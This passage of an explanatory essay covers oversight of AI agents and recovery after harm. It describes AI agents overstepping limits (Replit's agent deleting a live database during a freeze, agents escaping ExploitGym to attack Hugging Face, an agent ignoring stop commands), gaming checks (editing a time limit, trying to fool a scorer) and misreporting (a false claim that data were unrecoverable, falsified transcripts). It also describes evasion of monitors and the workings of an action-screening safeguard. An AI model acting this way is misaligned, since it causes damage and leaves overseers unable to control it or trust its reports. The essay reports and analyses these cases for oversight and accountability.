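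If reviewers run out of attention, an obvious response is to require less of it. Mitchell and her co-authors themselves recommend several ways to do this, including limits on what an agent may do without approval, automated checks before human review, and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together.

Limited permissions are the simplest measure because they do not depend on anyone's attention. If the parent gives the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it, the agent cannot spend $2,000, however quickly she clicks "approve". In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database, which it could not have done without access to it. But a limit works only if the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, in which experiments ran past their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to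 extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Limits also restrict useful work. Anthropic notes that isolating an agent from the network is safe, but that each new capability then has to be set up.

Automated screening deals with actions that the limits allow. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual and team plans. As its engineers first described it, the system sorts actions into three groups:

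- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead.
- Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
- A language model screens the rest, including most commands and web requests, and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user has not authorised.

When the screen blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the screen blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system consults the user.

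In the engineers' tests, the screen blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates measured in the tests, the screen would block about eight of the dangerous actions and four harmless ones, and let the other two dangerous ones through. A person who reviewed the 12 blocked actions would find that most were dangerous, so she would have a reason to read each one carefully.

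In the test with paid testers, adding human approval to everything the screen allowed would have helped little, because people rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to the user, and the results its tools return, from the screen's input, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The engineers did this so that the agent's explanations could not lead the screen to approve something dangerous. When they put the explanations and tool results back, the screen did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. They suggest that the screen does better without this material because it has less to process and the agent's framing has less influence. None of these studies tested whether people, too, would approve fewer dangerous commands if they saw the command before the agent's reason for it.

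Screening also has to withstand attackers, who may hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks for Anthropic. The screen's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions succeeded when auto mode was on. This is weak evidence that the screen works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off.

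In both accounts, Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes actions, such as changes to the systems that run a live service. People also know best what they meant. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user could have settled the matter. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies welcomed clarifying questions, and some wanted the agent to ask them all at once.

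People can also check an agent's work quickly if someone has worked out what to look at. In the fruit-fly laboratory, one researcher checked an analysis of walking by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two lines. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it does not, he can tell without reading the trace that something is wrong with the data or the analysis. However, this check can miss errors. Two programming languages used in the laboratory number video frames differently, one from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooks this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the plot still looks normal.

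## How do explanations help recovery after harm?

An overseer who misses a fault may still be able to limit the damage. Suppose a software update makes the scan tool miss small bleeds, and the hospital notices three weeks later. Recovery then has five stages, and each needs different information.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Containing the damage | Switches the tool off or returns to the old version | Which machines run the new version, and which other systems use its output |
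| Restoring what was lost | Has radiologists reread the scans and corrects the reports | Which scans the tool processed, and the original images |
| Finding the cause | Compares the two versions on the same scans | The exact versions and settings, and a faithful explanation of why their outputs differ |
| Repairing the system | Has the developer correct the tool, then tests it | Whether the correction removes the cause without creating new errors |
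| Compensating people | Tells patients and pays those it harmed | Who suffered which delay, and what difference the delay made |

Containment requires the least explanation, because the hospital can switch the tool off without knowing why it fails. Repair requires the most, because a plausible but false account of the cause would lead the developer to correct the wrong thing.

Containing an AI agent also requires a way to stop it without its cooperation. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* how a researcher at Meta gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, so she had to end the process by hand.

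After an accident, the agent's account of what happened can suggest where to look, but the agent may not have checked the facts. Recovery therefore depends on logs that the agent cannot edit and backups that it cannot delete.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent responded that it had run commands without permission.

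Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, which was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts, including his later discovery that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin could not have known from the conversation alone that the agent's admission was true but its claim about recovery was false.

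The false claim itself delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. SaaStr concluded that companies need backup and recovery procedures that they have verified independently and that do not rely on information from the AI. This seems right, although most of the public detail about the incident comes from Lemkin himself.

Replit's databases run on a service from Neon, which typically keeps up to seven days of changes. Replit can use this history to open a temporary copy of the database from an earlier moment. A person can inspect this copy without touching the live version and check whether the data still exist, whatever the agent has told them. Replit lets only people who can already edit the database restore it.

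A rollback can also destroy data worth keeping. If a company restores Monday's database on Thursday, it loses three days of orders unless it has a separate record of them. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback discards later edits and the agent's conversation. Anyone who wants to find the cause should therefore copy the conversation and logs before restoring anything.

A record of approvals is not enough to find the cause of the harm. Huang gives the example of a log with 47 approvals from a user, which shows that she allowed each step but not what the steps led to. To reconstruct a deletion, an investigator would also need to know what the database contained before and after each command.

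### How two companies found the same incident

A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to attack a practice program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got out of the test environment, exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026.

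OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the following dates:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving one another messages, but advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
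- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data were safe.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. While investigating, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies made the connection by comparing their own records, without relying on any agent's explanation of what happened.

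Hugging Face had also contained its side of the attack before anyone knew who was responsible. It cut off access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, it had reportedly stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

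Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In June, its staff had an alert and a roughly correct explanation of it, but they did not recognise how serious it was. Leaders responsible for incidents did not learn how significant the messages between agents were.

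### What the agents' reasoning revealed

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited chains of thought.

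Roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out early on how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, so they were looking for a way to fool it and get a passing score.

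This belief was mistaken. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator with only a log of the break-in would probably have concluded that the agents wanted data or solutions. Their messages and reasoning suggested a different motive, based on their mistaken belief about the test.

METR's researchers had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one reason.

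| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

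These accounts overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or transcripts. METR's is more detailed, but its researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two main motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters for repair because keeping solutions off the internet might help against behavior aimed at copying them, but would do little about behavior aimed at deceiving a scorer.

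The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger, because many of them wrote that they were. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### How sure the investigators were

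The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had learned to falsify parts of them. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. The agents' reasoning usually showed what they were doing, and they seemed uninterested in falsifying that reasoning.

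OpenAI states that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record, and an investigator would need that record to find out which entries in the transcripts were false.

Other gaps were easier to measure. METR took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and estimated that it had transcripts for a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is good evidence of which agent wrote which message, but not of whether the agents gave their real reasons.

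METR was less sure of its analysis. The transcripts were too long to read, so its researchers relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that people did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but was not confident that it would have. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

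### From cause to repair

OpenAI traces the attack partly to the test itself. The test included 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also reviewed earlier training and found that this training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not meant to use. In one training run that contributed to the main model, such probing became more common over time.

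The part about training comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the planned repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, which could take weeks or months. They would also need to rerun the model under different conditions, which METR could not do because OpenAI had locked the model away as part of containment.

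OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight. The alert on 27 June did not stop the agents, so an earlier one might not have either. OpenAI addresses that failure more directly with a new rule that staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

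### The cost of finding out late

In another case, OpenAI agents gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government was told in September. The government therefore went at least two months after the access without a warning from OpenAI to check its records, replace passwords or consider whether to notify patients.

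Evidence can disappear during such a delay. If a portal keeps detailed logs for 90 days, its entries for 15 June will be gone by mid-September. The operator may then be unable to show that nobody read a patient's file, even if nobody did. A seven-day database history like the one at Neon would have expired long before August.

Better explanations can shorten only the part of the delay before OpenAI discovered the access. A readable log might have helped OpenAI discover it before August. Once OpenAI knew, people had to decide whether to tell the government.

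### Explanations for the people affected

A person who has lost a benefit or a loan usually cannot see the organisation's logs. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her the right to access her personal data. If the decision was fully automated, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must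 give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

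This right is broader than the one under the GDPR because it also applies when a human made the final decision. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it would generally not cover a scan tool that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The rules for the listed systems now start in December 2027, so Article 86 may have little effect before then.

### Debts that nobody explained

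Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without a usable explanation. Between 2015 and 2019, it looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while she was unemployed, but averaging would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. Unless she could produce evidence such as old payslips, the government could demand money back.

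The calculation was simple and involved no AI. Anyone who saw it beside their own payslips could have spotted the error. But the letters did not make the calculation clear, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised them in 2017 as unclear and incomplete. Many people had to disprove a debt without knowing how the government had calculated it.

Some people did challenge their debts. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove that a debt existed. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher body, and it kept using the method on other people. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so people with the same problem could not easily learn of them. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million.

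Better letters would probably have helped more people contest their debts, but they might not have ended the scheme, because some of the people who could have stopped it already had the explanation they needed. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on averaging.

### Changing one's situation or contesting an error

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes that counterfactual explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result in future. Contesting a decision can require different information from getting a better result later.

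Suppose a bank approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 50

with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 80 − 45 = 35, so she is 15 points short. Each extra thousand of income adds two points, and each thousand of debt she repays adds three. She would therefore qualify with 7.5 more income (15 / 2) or 5 less debt (15 / 3). She could also combine the two, for example by earning 3 more and owing 3 less, which adds 6 + 9 = 15 points.

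Reducing the debt is the smaller change in money, but it may not be easier. If she has no savings and expects a pay rise, she may prefer to wait. The advice is useful only if the bank still uses the same rule when she reapplies.

Now suppose that she owes only 10, because the bank's records still include a loan of 5 that she has repaid. Her true score is 80 − 30 = 50, so she already qualifies, and the bank needs to correct its records and decide again. If the bank tells her only that 5 less debt would qualify her, she might suspect a mistake or spend months saving to repay money she does not owe. To contest the decision, she needs to see that the bank used a debt of 15 and where that figure came from.

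A counterfactual explanation can also hide an unfair rule. Suppose her debt is correctly recorded as 10, but the bank deducts 15 points from everyone in her postcode. Her score is again 35, and 7.5 more income would still be enough. The explanation would help her get a loan, but would not reveal the deduction that she might want to challenge.

There is some evidence that people value explanations and the chance to contest a decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions in invented scenarios. Participants thought the information they received was fairer when they were given explanations, and thought the procedure was fairer when there was a way to contest the decision. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either.

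These are opinions about fairness and do not show that explanations help people find errors or win appeals. Direct evidence on whether they do seems scarce. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in half of the applicants' files and comparing how often people challenge wrong and correct decisions.

### Reporting serious incidents

People can contest only decisions they know about, so regulators also need reports from companies. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

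The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It normally has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, which is sensible because finding the cause can take months and other organisations may need to contain the damage at once.

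These deadlines start only when the provider knows about the incident, so they would not have shortened the first part of the delay in a case like Medicare's. Article 73 probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was an internal prototype, not a high-risk product on the market. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

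After reporting an incident, the provider has to investigate it and correct the system. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. If the scan tool's developer retrained it immediately and kept no copy of the faulty version, nobody could rerun that version on the scans it had misread.
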